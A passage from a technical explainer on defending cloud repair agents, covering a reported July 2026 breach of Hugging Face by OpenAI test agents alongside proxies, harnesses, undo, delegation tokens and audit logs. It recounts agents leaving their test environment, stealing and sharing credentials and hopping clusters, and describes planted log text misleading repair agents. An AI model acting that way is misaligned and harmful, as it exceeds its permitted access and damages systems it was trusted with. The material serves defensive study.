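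The protections on the code host only partly worked. The agents opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code, and Hugging Face's rules prevented them from altering the scripts that build its software. But according to OpenAI, they got the repository's automated checks to run a small program that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change, but the agents' code had already run in the pipeline. In a pipeline like BerriAI's, where every step could read the publishing tokens, that would have been enough to steal the tokens.

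### Which repair cuts which link

Hugging Face confirmed in its disclosure that it had closed the flaws in dataset processing, tightened its rules on new pods, replaced credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Delinea's account of the other repairs in the table comes from the later timeline.

| Repair | Link it affects |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaws in dataset processing | Uploaded file to worker |
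| Blocked pods from the metadata service | Worker to machine identity |
| Tightened the rules on which pods a cluster accepts | Storage driver to root |
| Shut down the connector in order to rebuild it | One cluster to the others |
| Replaced all credentials, including the signing key | Stolen secrets to the network, database, clusters and code host |
| Rebuilt the machines and one core cluster | None, but it removes anything the agents left behind |

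Of these measures, blocking the metadata service probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it is a settings change and would have stopped this route at its first step inside the cluster. It does nothing against an intruder who already has root on the machine.

Rebuilding the connector will permanently cut its link only if each cluster gets a separate credential with limited rights. But if the company stored all these credentials in one secret object, an intruder could again take them in a single read.

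Replacing a credential makes the stolen copy useless but leaves the access path open, so the next intruder who reads the same secret gets the new key. Replacement is still essential because nobody can recall the stolen copies. In September, *Swarm traces* found some of Hugging Face's stolen keys in public web links, where they had been for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked them in July, but many organisations are much slower. The security company GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026).

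Hugging Face also replaced credentials on untouched clusters. Delinea, which sells credential-management tools, argues that a company that uses shared, long-lived keys has little choice but to do this, because it can't prove where an intruder did not use them.

### Does speed change what segmentation must do?

Hugging Face considers the weaknesses familiar and writes that a capable human could have found and exploited them, in a passage skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had already published the route from a pod, through the machine's credentials, to control of an Amazon cluster. The security company Elastic also calls the path familiar. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) sees a classic failure of isolation, though he is mainly criticising OpenAI's test environment.

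The breakdown of actions by phase supports this view more than the headline total does. Delinea attributes only 271 of the recovered actions, about 1.5%, to the phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. A small human team could carry out that many in a few days.

The argument for a real change rests on the agents' search for a route through the systems. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated their work, and OpenAI describes them sharing stolen credentials and techniques. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) calls the attack "very sophisticated". Each flaw could still have been ordinary, because the difficult part was finding a sequence of flaws that connected systems run by different teams.

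Repetition helps an intruder here, as it does with planted log entries. If each independent attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 20 attempts get through about 2% of the time and 2,000 attempts about 86%, so a barrier that relies on the attacker giving up loses most of its effectiveness. Repetition doesn't help an intruder who lacks the necessary permission, because every attempt has zero chance of success. The weaknesses at Hugging Face were ordinary, but automated attackers make it much riskier to leave such weaknesses in place on the assumption that nobody will combine them.

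Speed also limits what human responders can do, but here they had time to intervene, because more than two hours passed between when the agents read the 136 keys and when they used the connector. Hugging Face's security tools connected the warning signs but failed to rate them as urgent or alert the on-call team. Hugging Face now aims to alert a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An alert that fast might have prevented the jump to other clusters, but once the agents had the shared credential, one second was too short for anyone to react.

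Short-lived credentials have a similar limit. Tailscale, whose software runs the private network that the agents joined, argues that companies tolerated long-lived keys because human intruders were slow. But the agents used the network key an hour after they read it, so even a key that lasted a day would have let them in. Checking where a request comes from can block a stolen credential the first time it is used. Most of the 181 enrolments came from a machine outside Hugging Face, which plans to enforce such checks more strictly. An intruder inside a compromised machine would still pass them and could then do whatever the stolen credential allowed.

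## Limiting what repair tools may do: restricted actions, approval and undo

A stolen credential or a misled agent can do as much damage as its permissions allow. Repair tools are hard to restrict because least privilege requires choosing permissions in advance for a known task, but in an emergency a repair tool has to act quickly on whichever service has failed, often in a way nobody planned. BerriAI ran into this conflict in October 2026, when it relaxed its approval rule to speed up bug fixes and an attacker used the relaxed rule to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM.

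Google reduces the conflict by putting a checking program between its engineers and its live systems, and researchers at Tata have built a similar layer for AI agents. A third design, STRATUS, gives its repair agent more freedom and undoes any changes that make matters worse.

### Google's production proxies

Google's engineers do most administrative work by typing commands, some of which can switch off a server. *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk by Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in an unused cluster but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts it down in a live one. It also shows how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%, for a team of 14. For 100 such teams, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%.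 The chance that at least one engineer's account is stolen grows in the same way.

Zero Touch Prod is Google's programme for removing this kind of access. Every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through a recorded emergency procedure. The design predates AI repair agents, and Czapiński and Wolafka were concerned with human mistakes and malicious employees. Google's stated goal for routine maintenance is still to use automation, proxies and audited emergency access.

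In a book for engineers, Google describes a proxy called Tool Proxy, which works as follows:

1. An engineer sends a command to the proxy instead of the server.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks a policy that lists who may run which tools.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from a member of a second group.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output.

The servers refuse direct connections outside emergencies, so engineers can't bypass the proxy. A proxy can also limit how quickly changes take effect. Separate safety checks can block the shutdown of a service that still has users, or prevent several automated systems from rebooting much of the fleet at once.

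A proxy can replace a general command line with a short list of checked actions if its policy is narrow. Google's sample policy lets an administrator run its cluster-management tool with any options once a lead has approved. That restricts which program runs but leaves the approver to judge what it will do. AI agents have a similar problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default. An agent with permission to restart a test server might therefore also be able to restart the payment system.

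Google's proxy forwards the caller's identity and acts with the caller's rights, so callers gain no extra permissions by using it. This avoids the mistake in Hardy's compiler, which used its own permissions to carry out customers' requests. But Google acknowledges that an adversary could take over the proxy. The attacker might then be able to impersonate any caller, unless the target systems can independently verify the forwarded identity.

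### Where the 13% estimate comes from

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of outages. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for which outages were in scope, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides don't give the criteria or the sample size.

The two published versions also use different denominators. The slides refer to 13% of outages "in scope", while the book refers to all the outages Google evaluated. If only half of the evaluated outages were in scope, 13% of those would be 6.5% of the total. In either case, reviewers had to judge in hindsight what a control would have changed.

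The estimate covers outages, so it doesn't measure how many break-ins the proxies would prevent. But it suggests that mistakes with powerful commands are common enough to justify the cost of a proxy, and Czapiński and Wolafka report that the savings were well above the investment.

### Emergency access

The proxy and the approval service can fail when engineers need them. Google calls bypassing them "break-glass" access, and the talk describes a fallback for each type of failure. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason. Such a request should probably alert security staff. If the proxy can't reach another service it needs, it can switch to an emergency mode and, for example, store its logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer can temporarily join a group with direct access.

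Each of these fallbacks restores some of the access the proxy took away, so an attacker may try to cause the failure that activates it. Google suggests tracking how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. An increase would show that the normal route is too slow and that people are getting used to bypassing it.

An AI agent should probably not have emergency access at all. Planted text can make an ordinary fault look urgent, and a language model can easily write a convincing reason for acting without approval. The agent can call an engineer instead, though this gives up some of the speed that makes automated repair attractive.

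### A harness for cloud-engineering agents

The software around a language model that runs its tool calls is often called a harness. Sakhinana and Runkana, at Tata's research centre, built a "zero-trust" harness, which checks every request no matter where it comes from. A blog post, *Agentic Cloud Engineering* (2026), describes its main controls:

- **Identity.** Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, so the harness can attribute every tool call to one agent.
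- **Permissions.** Each agent has an explicit list of tools and permissions and inherits nothing else. Further limits on cost and blast radius apply to each task.
- **Isolation.** Deployments run in a sandbox that can contact only declared network addresses.
- **Bounded retries.** A run may use up to 20 recovery attempts, 120 minutes, 500 tool calls and 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

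A separate program enforces the permissions. By contrast, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its core policy engine in the same process as the agent, and *AgentKernel* (2026) explains that a compromised agent could therefore alter the rules or skip the check.

The harness also checks the live system before letting an agent move to the next stage, for instance by confirming that the new pods are running. *Bounded Loops* (2026) criticises the dominant agent frameworks for accepting the agent's own report that it has finished. When the Tata researchers replaced their checks with such reports, four steps that should have stopped went ahead.

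The researchers tested the harness on 140 tasks, each under six controlled failure conditions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.0% of tasks, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, completed 56.4%. Every run with each of the four models ended within its limits. The harness blocked every unauthorised tool call and allowed 139 of 140 authorised requests. Without the recovery loop, GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell to 12.9%. A single attempt was likely to go wrong because the researchers had introduced failures on purpose, but a real repair agent also works on systems that are already failing.

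The perfect blocking rate shows that the harness enforces its list of permissions, but it doesn't show that every permitted action is safe. The blog post describes faults and forbidden requests but no attempts to deceive the agents. If a false log entry led an agent to make a harmful change that its permissions allowed, the harness would not block it.

The retry limit is also too high to stop an attacker, since planted text that fails once can get up to 20 more chances. It controls cost and prevents endless repair loops, as its designers intended.

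*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews, found that teams deliberately restrict the autonomy of deployed agents to make them reliable. Bilal and colleagues propose that the rules for each level of autonomy should cover tools, checks, required evidence, budgets and the duty to roll back.

### STRATUS: repairs that can be undone

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, take a different approach to mistakes. Their system has four agents, which detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The first two can only read. The repair agent can change the system, in batches of up to 20 commands:

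1. STRATUS records the state of the system.
2. The repair agent runs the batch.
3. STRATUS measures the severity of the fault again. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than before, and otherwise restores the recorded state.

The severity of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive and express how much each matters. In one example, the agent stops a service, installs a fix and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is off, then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs faulty software and severity reaches 30. STRATUS undoes the batch and severity returns to 15.

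If only one agent changes the system at a time and undo works perfectly, each batch either leaves severity no higher or is undone, so severity between batches can never exceed its starting value. STRATUS therefore refuses actions it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. It also blocks interactive shells and scripts, because a single command is much easier to check.

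The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two collections of simulated faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench.

| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| No retries | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

The next-best agent solved 6 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, but it took under four minutes on average, while STRATUS took more than 13 minutes. Trying repairs and reversing them is slow, which matters during an outage.

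Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab but none on ITBench. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the failed pods removed the simulated fault, so the agent rarely needed riskier repairs. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loophole, because a restart can clear the alert without fixing the defect.

They ran each of the 90 problems in their own benchmark three times. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5%, the best result, which they credit to undo and retry. However, Claude Code with the same model repaired 75.6% without STRATUS's undo mechanism, only eight fewer of the 270 runs. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. Undo may therefore improve the success rate less with newer models than it did with GPT-4o, though it still limits the damage from a bad repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native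 Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test beds.

### What undo cannot restore

A company can restore a configuration because it has kept a copy of the old one, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. If a misled agent gives an attacker access to the secret store for 30 seconds, undo can remove the access, but the attacker still has everything they copied. The company must then replace the credentials, as Hugging Face did. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with outside systems make perfect undo difficult.

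STRATUS might not try to undo the change, because a leak triggers no alert, breaks no service commitment and takes no machine out of service. The attacker may also control the severity measure. In the AIOpsDoom trials, the attacker's own failed requests raised the alert. If the attacker stopped sending them after a harmful downgrade, severity would fall, and STRATUS would treat the downgrade as a successful repair and keep it. A rule that also rejected new permissions, unknown package sources and versions with known flaws would catch some of these changes.

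Undo can also be incomplete inside the agent. The server that runs a language model often keeps a cache of text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which cached text from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Without that step, planted text could keep influencing an agent after STRATUS had reversed its changes.

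STRATUS also assumes that nobody else is changing the system, but its lock applies only to its own agents. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that tries to delete a virtual machine while another tries to replace it. The first may keep retrying until it deletes the replacement. Undo could cause a similar conflict by restoring a stolen permission that an engineer revoked during the repair. Li and colleagues are building a layer that checks each planned change against the others before it reaches the cloud provider.

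Irreversible actions have to be checked before they run. One option is to hold outgoing messages and other external actions in a queue until a separate program approves them.

### A restart tool and a shell

Suppose an online shop runs 40 services on Kubernetes, and an attacker has misled its repair agent. The agent might only be able to choose a service and restart it, or it might have a shell (a general command line) inside every service.

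| What the attacker wants | Restart-only tool | Shell | Does undo help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the shop | Yes, with repeated restarts | Yes | It can restore the service but not the lost sales |
| Read passwords and customer data | No | Yes, whatever each service can read | No |
| Steal service account tokens | No | Yes, where services hold them | No; the company must revoke them |
| Install malicious software | Only if a restart loads something already altered | Yes, where the service's rights allow | It can remove the software but not reverse what it did |
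| Destroy evidence | Anything held only in memory | Also files and logs the service can delete | Only where there is a backup |

The shell gives an attacker the credentials for the next step in an attack chain, while the restart tool mostly lets them disrupt services. But after an attack like the one on Trivy, a restart could also load malicious code if the service fetches its software by version label.

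A rate limit reduces the damage from repeated restarts. At one restart every ten minutes, an attacker would need six and a half hours to restart all 40 services. But if a real fault required restarting all 40, customers would wait just as long unless an engineer lifted the limit.

Operators often restart a Kubernetes service by making a small change to the object that defines it. RBAC doesn't distinguish this change from one that replaces the software, so even a carefully reduced cluster role may allow both. The shop therefore needs a proxy that accepts only a service name, and it must keep the underlying credential away from the agent.

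A restart-only tool also can't correct a wrong port number or restore a missing database user. Its owners have to either leave these faults to people or add a specific, checked action for each.

### Approval when an agent makes the request

Google's rule requires two people to agree on a sensitive change. When an agent makes the request, as in Microsoft's Review mode, only one person is involved, and that person may know only what the agent has reported.

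Requiring approval could also give engineers too many requests to review carefully. STRATUS runs without human approval, but it can make up to ten attempts at a problem, each with up to 20 commands, so an engineer approving every command might face up to 200 requests. On AIOpsLab, it retried at least five times in more than 30% of problems. Approving each attempt's commands as a batch would reduce the maximum to ten decisions per problem, but the engineer might still read the eighth request less carefully than the first. Approving only the first attempt would cover very little, since that attempt solved just two of the 13 problems.

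Approvals can also last longer than the approver intended. When an agent retries, delegates a task or restarts after a crash, it may carry out the same approved action several times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a remedy in which the system that issues an approval keeps a permanent count of how often that approval has been used.

Some harmful requests look routine, like the downgrades in the AIOpsDoom trials. Czapiński and Wolafka had noticed years earlier that even if Google's systems ran only reviewed software, an engineer acting alone could downgrade a service to an old version with a known security flaw. A second person might stop this, but only if they knew about the flaw. A proxy that checks the version against a list of known flaws would be more reliable than a person, who can get tired.

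An approver who sees only the agent's summary relies on an agent that may have been deceived. The proxy should also show the exact change. Kubernetes can process many requests as a dry run, which previews the result without applying it. STRATUS shows this preview to its repair agent, and a proxy could show it to the approver. The preview would show if a supposed database repair also granted a new permission, but not whether the database caused the fault.

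None of this helps if the attacker controls the approver's account, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

### Does it help to separate diagnosis from repair?

A read-only diagnosis agent can't change the system directly, even if it makes a mistake or someone steals its credentials. But if a repair agent carries out whatever the diagnosis agent recommends, an attacker who misleads the diagnosis agent also controls the repair agent. The imaginary company from the first section became safer by removing the diagnosis agent's power to order repairs. Splitting a single agent into two without removing that power would have achieved much less.

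Repair agents don't always follow the diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89% of faults after a correct diagnosis and 62% after an incorrect one. It made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one, because it could see that the fault was still there. Checking whether the fault remains is good protection against honest mistakes, but it is weaker against an attacker who can make the symptoms stop as soon as the agent has made the harmful change.

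Limiting what the diagnosis agent can pass on would help more. If it sends free text, it can pass on planted instructions along with the diagnosis. Suppose it can only choose one of the shop's 40 services and one of three actions (restart the service, add capacity or return to the last approved version). That leaves 120 possible orders, and engineers can decide in advance which are safe, which need approval and which to forbid.

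Bilal and colleagues similarly separate permission to propose a change from permission to make it, so an agent can draft an unusual repair but not apply it. When a fault needs something outside the 120 orders, an engineer has to review the draft and make the change, so the repair takes as long as the engineer needs.

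## Recording who caused an action across a chain of tools

An engineer who wants to know why a repair tool made a harmful change will usually start with the audit log, which records who did what. This works well when one person uses one tool. But when tools call one another, each tends to record only its immediate caller, so the last tool's log shows a legitimate service account doing permitted work.

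### Four logs for one rollback

Suppose an outsider has planted a false explanation for failed payments in the logs of the imaginary company from the first section. Dana, a dashboard user, asks the diagnosis agent about the failures. The agent accepts the false explanation and orders a rollback to version 3.1 of the payment service, which has a known security flaw.

| Log | Time | Caller | Entry |
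|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent | 14:02:05 | Dana | Asked why payments are failing |
| Remediation agent | 14:02:41 | Diagnosis agent | Requested a rollback of the payment service |
| Deployment pipeline | 14:02:44 | Remediation agent | Requested payment service 3.1 |
| Cluster | 14:02:58 | Deployment pipeline | Replaced payment service 3.2 with 3.1 |

The cluster's entry looks like any other installation that day. To trace it back to Dana, an investigator has to match entries by time and content. If five requests fit at each of the three handovers, there are 5³ = 125 possible chains. Tools can pass along a shared request number, which makes matching easy, but a compromised tool can attach any number to its requests.

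### Passing identity along

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to carry the original user's identity through such a chain. The standard, also known as RFC 8693, extends OAuth, a common system for giving programs limited access to a service. When the remediation agent needs the pipeline, the exchange works like this:

1. The agent takes the token that came with the diagnosis agent's request and sends it to the company's authorization server, along with a token that proves its own identity.
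2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for the user.
3. The server issues a new token for use at the pipeline. This token can have narrow permissions and expire within a minute.

The new token can use impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only Dana, and the pipeline can't tell the agent from her. With delegation, it names Dana as the subject and the remediation agent as the actor. Each later exchange adds the newest actor and keeps the earlier ones nested inside. If every tool uses delegation and copies the result into its log, the four entries identify the callers as follows:

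| Log | On behalf of | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent | Dana | Dana herself | None |
| Remediation agent | Dana | Diagnosis agent | None |
| Deployment pipeline | Dana | Remediation agent | Diagnosis agent |
| Cluster | Dana | Deployment pipeline | Remediation agent, diagnosis agent |

The cluster's entry now contains the whole chain. The token could also have prevented the rollback, because the cluster can check Dana's rights as well as the pipeline's and refuse if she isn't allowed to replace software. That would solve this confused deputy problem, but the agents could then never make a repair that the person asking wasn't allowed to make. Under the standard, the names of the earlier actors are "informational only", so the cluster must not base its decision on them. Enforcing a rule against installations that started with the diagnosis agent would require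 another mechanism.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain of actors across several exchanges. A tool that uses its own service account instead of exchanging the token it received can therefore start a new chain and lose Dana's name. The paper proposes that each actor sign a proof of its own step, linked to the steps before it, so an auditor doesn't have to rely entirely on the authorization server.

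Another proposal, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), is to issue a single token when a request enters an organisation's systems. The token is meant to preserve the identities of the user and the programs throughout the chain. It records who started the request and for what purpose, and later programs can't change this, according to the *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (2026) from the IETF, which develops internet standards. Both proposals are still drafts.

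An alert can also start the chain without a human user. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would then record the agent as acting for itself. But whether Dana or an alert starts the diagnosis, the outsider who planted the false explanation doesn't appear in the chain, because token exchange records who passed on authority and the outsider had none. The outsider was connected to the agent only through data. In Dana's case, the complete record points to an innocent person.

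### Recording what the agent read

To find the outsider, investigators need to know which data led to the order. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from November 2026, proposes recording every state transfer. A state transfer happens when information moves between the model's current prompt, the session transcript, long-term memory, and the outside systems the agent works on, or when one agent hands a task to another.

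| Transfer | What happens | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads a log, web page or command result | Source, trust label and hash of the text |
| Context assembly | Software adds rules, tool descriptions and memories to the prompt | Hashes of these items and the decisions to admit memories |
| Compaction | Software shortens a long prompt | Which identifiers and user restrictions it kept or dropped |
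| Memory write | The agent stores something for later | Source, writer and result of any verification |
| Consolidation | Software merges stored memories | The original entries and any it replaced |
| Action | The agent changes an outside system | Tool, values, inputs, and the approval with its number of uses |
| Rollback | Software restores an earlier state | Matching identifiers for the system, transcript, memory and model server's cache |
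| Delegation | The agent gives another agent a task | Task, inputs, permissions and result |

In Dana's case, an investigator could start with the rollback order, find the log entry among its inputs, and see that the entry contained untrusted text. The investigator would still have to connect that text to a person, perhaps through the website's access log.

Recording changes to the prompt and memory is important because software can remove an instruction without anyone noticing. The paper cites a test in which programs that shortened prompts kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average. In another test, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model dropped the limits on how a source could be used when memories were merged. Without these records, an investigator might blame the model for ignoring a restriction it never received.

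The records mostly contain identifiers, labels and hashes. Storing full text would take far more space, and the text often includes passwords and personal data that the company would then have to protect in a second place. At the measured average of 524 bytes per record, a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte.

A hash lets an investigator confirm that a stored document is the one the agent read, but it can't recreate a deleted document. The design therefore keeps text that reviewers may need in a separate encrypted or restricted store. It can also protect fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, so someone without the key can't find them by hashing likely values and comparing the results.

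The researchers tested the design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal, and half contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as an agent reusing an old approval after a rollback.

| Records available | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
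| Transfer records, checks by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the information linking each output to its inputs lowered the success rate for identifying the faulty step from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop from removing any one part. Recording took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds for every kind of transfer.

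The comparison favours transfer records because the researchers chose faults that occur during transfers, and a log of tool calls can't show most of those faults. The test shows that the records are sufficient for these six faults, but not how many real attacks they would expose. Zero false alarms in 120 normal runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or up to about 25 false alarms a day at a company with 1,000 daily runs. The researchers haven't yet tested the design on live production systems.

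### Keeping the log out of the attacker's reach

All of this assumes the attacker can't change the log. At the imaginary company, the deployment pipeline installs and configures the log collector, so an attacker who controls the pipeline could switch off collection before installing anything malicious.

The company should send its records to a separate store where the monitored tools can add entries but can't change or delete them. The store needs its own administrator, whose credentials the pipeline, the secret store and the cluster administrator can't access. No path in the identity graph should lead from a monitored tool to the record store's administrator. An alarm should go off when a source stops sending records, because an attacker who can't erase old entries may try to prevent new ones.

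Hash chains make tampering easier to detect. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone edits record 500, it no longer matches the hash in record 501. But someone who can rewrite the whole store can recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In synthetic tests, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered records and added about 48 microseconds per event.

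An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Attackers can flood it with irrelevant events or act through a channel that nobody logs. Eavesdroppers on Azure SRE Agent, for example, would have left no trace for the customer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* leaves both problems open.

### When a language model reads the evidence

Companies may use language models to read logs that are too long for people. False log entries then become a problem again, this time because an attacker can use them to mislead the investigation. A tamper-proof store doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the attacker's text along with everything else.

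*Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes three possible results. The report may present the attacker's version of events as fact, the agent may run queries outside the investigation, or false evidence may reach an analyst in an otherwise accurate report. The last could be especially hard to catch, since the accurate parts give the analyst a reason to trust the rest.

The paper's proposed safeguard separates the fields the cloud provider fills in, such as the time and the account, from those a client can choose, such as a file name. Software would shorten the client's text and mark it as data before the model reads it. The software that groups related events would never use that text in its original form. The prototype groups events only by the provider's fields, but it does not implement the rest of the safeguard.

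*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking where text came from, whether it has changed, and whether it contains commands or imitates the markers that separate parts of a prompt. These checks could catch crude attacks, but similar detectors mostly missed AIOpsDoom's planted text. An investigation agent should therefore have read-only access, and an analyst should be able to open the original entry behind each important claim in its report.

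### Reconstructing an attack from damaged records

Investigators often have to work with logs that an attacker has partly erased. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tries to fill the gaps without inventing evidence. A language model suggests what a missing step might have been, and a conventional program then looks for surviving evidence of that step, such as a matching network connection or file.

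If there is no such evidence, the program adds a penalty to a running total, based on how unusual the step's content and timing are. When the total passes a limit set using harmless activity, the program stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient. It rejects impossible sequences outright, such as an effect that comes before its cause. Its output keeps confirmed steps separate from inferred ones.

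The following results come from recordings of 32 Windows machines during 11 staged attacks, with GPT-4o as the language model. A link is one step from cause to effect, such as one program starting another.

| Condition of the records | Reported links that were correct | True links found | Investigations that reached the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missing | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% missing | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
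| 50% missing | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% missing | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% missing, plus false network records | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| The same, plus 30% of program-start records dropped | 76.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |

False records reduced accuracy more than missing ones. Raising the missing share from 30% to 70% lowered the share of correct links by 6.4 percentage points, and the system stopped early in nearly every case. Adding false network records equal to 5% of the network log lowered that share by 8.7 points, but the system hardly stopped more often. It could detect missing evidence but often failed to detect false evidence. This is a good reason to protect logs against false additions as well as deletion.

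With 30% of records missing, an ordinary agent with the same language model and equivalent search tools got 46.0% of its reported links right, so the separate checking program seems to help a lot. Even at 90.4%, all six links in a six-link chain would be correct only about 55% of the time (0.904⁶) if errors were independent.

HunterAgent also works only if at least one independent source of records survives. It may work less well on a chain of operations tools than on a single computer, where it can check programs and files against fixed rules of the operating system. Between tools, a false request from a compromised service account can look exactly like a real one.

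### Resources that nobody should touch

A fake resource, or decoy, gives investigators a clearer starting point because no legitimate task uses it, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (July 2026) describes a decoy Amazon storage area that appeared to hold a company's financial archive, with files named as if they contained keys and a database backup. When someone touched it, software grouped the events by network address, access key, account and storage area. A language model agent then looked up the surrounding activity and wrote a report.

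The researchers tried ten scenarios, including listing files, downloading them, deleting them and being refused access. The agent reconstructed nine completely. In the tenth, the intruder waited 20 minutes between listing the files and downloading one. The software treated a 15-minute pause as the end of a session, so the agent reported two unrelated incidents. An attacker who knew the limit could deliberately wait that long between steps.

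The researchers could trace every claim in the reports to the evidence. However, they scored the results themselves and didn't compare the agent with a simpler method or name the models. The reported time of four to five minutes is also hard to reconcile with the design, because it includes a three-minute wait for the session to end, while the stated rule requires 15 minutes. Under that rule, a report would take about 17 minutes.

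Decoys could be useful along the chains in this reference. For example, a false key among the 136 that the agents read at Hugging Face could have raised an alarm when they first tried it, though it would have done nothing if they had tried a real one first. A decoy also needs to be isolated, so that an attacker who takes it over can't use it to reach other systems.

### Can review keep pace?

A log entry prevents harm only if a program checks it before the action goes ahead. For example, the cluster can refuse Dana's rollback, or an agent's software can block a delegation that would pass on more permissions than the first agent has. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes checks by ordinary code that are fast enough for this. A report written afterwards can only guide the clean-up, such as by identifying which credentials to revoke.

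Human review of every action would be too slow. At 30 seconds each, reading the 17,613 actions recovered at Hugging Face would take about 147 hours. Automated reconstruction is much faster. HunterAgent averaged 42.8 seconds per investigation, but that is still too slow to keep up with a step like the agents' one-second jump between Hugging Face's clusters.

Speed also depends on how many alerts need investigating. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* gives the example of an account with a million events a day and a detector that flags one in 10,000, which leads to 100 investigations a day, or 50 hours of work if each takes an analyst half an hour. A decoy leads to far fewer investigations because the number depends on how often someone touches it, not on the size of the account, but it misses any attacker who doesn't touch it.

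A company could let software respond to alerts automatically, but an attacker might then trigger the response on purpose. A false log entry could lead an investigation agent to revoke the account of the engineer who was about to stop the attack. Automatic responses are safer if they rely on evidence the attacker can't write and are easy to reverse, such as suspending a credential as soon as someone uses it on a decoy.
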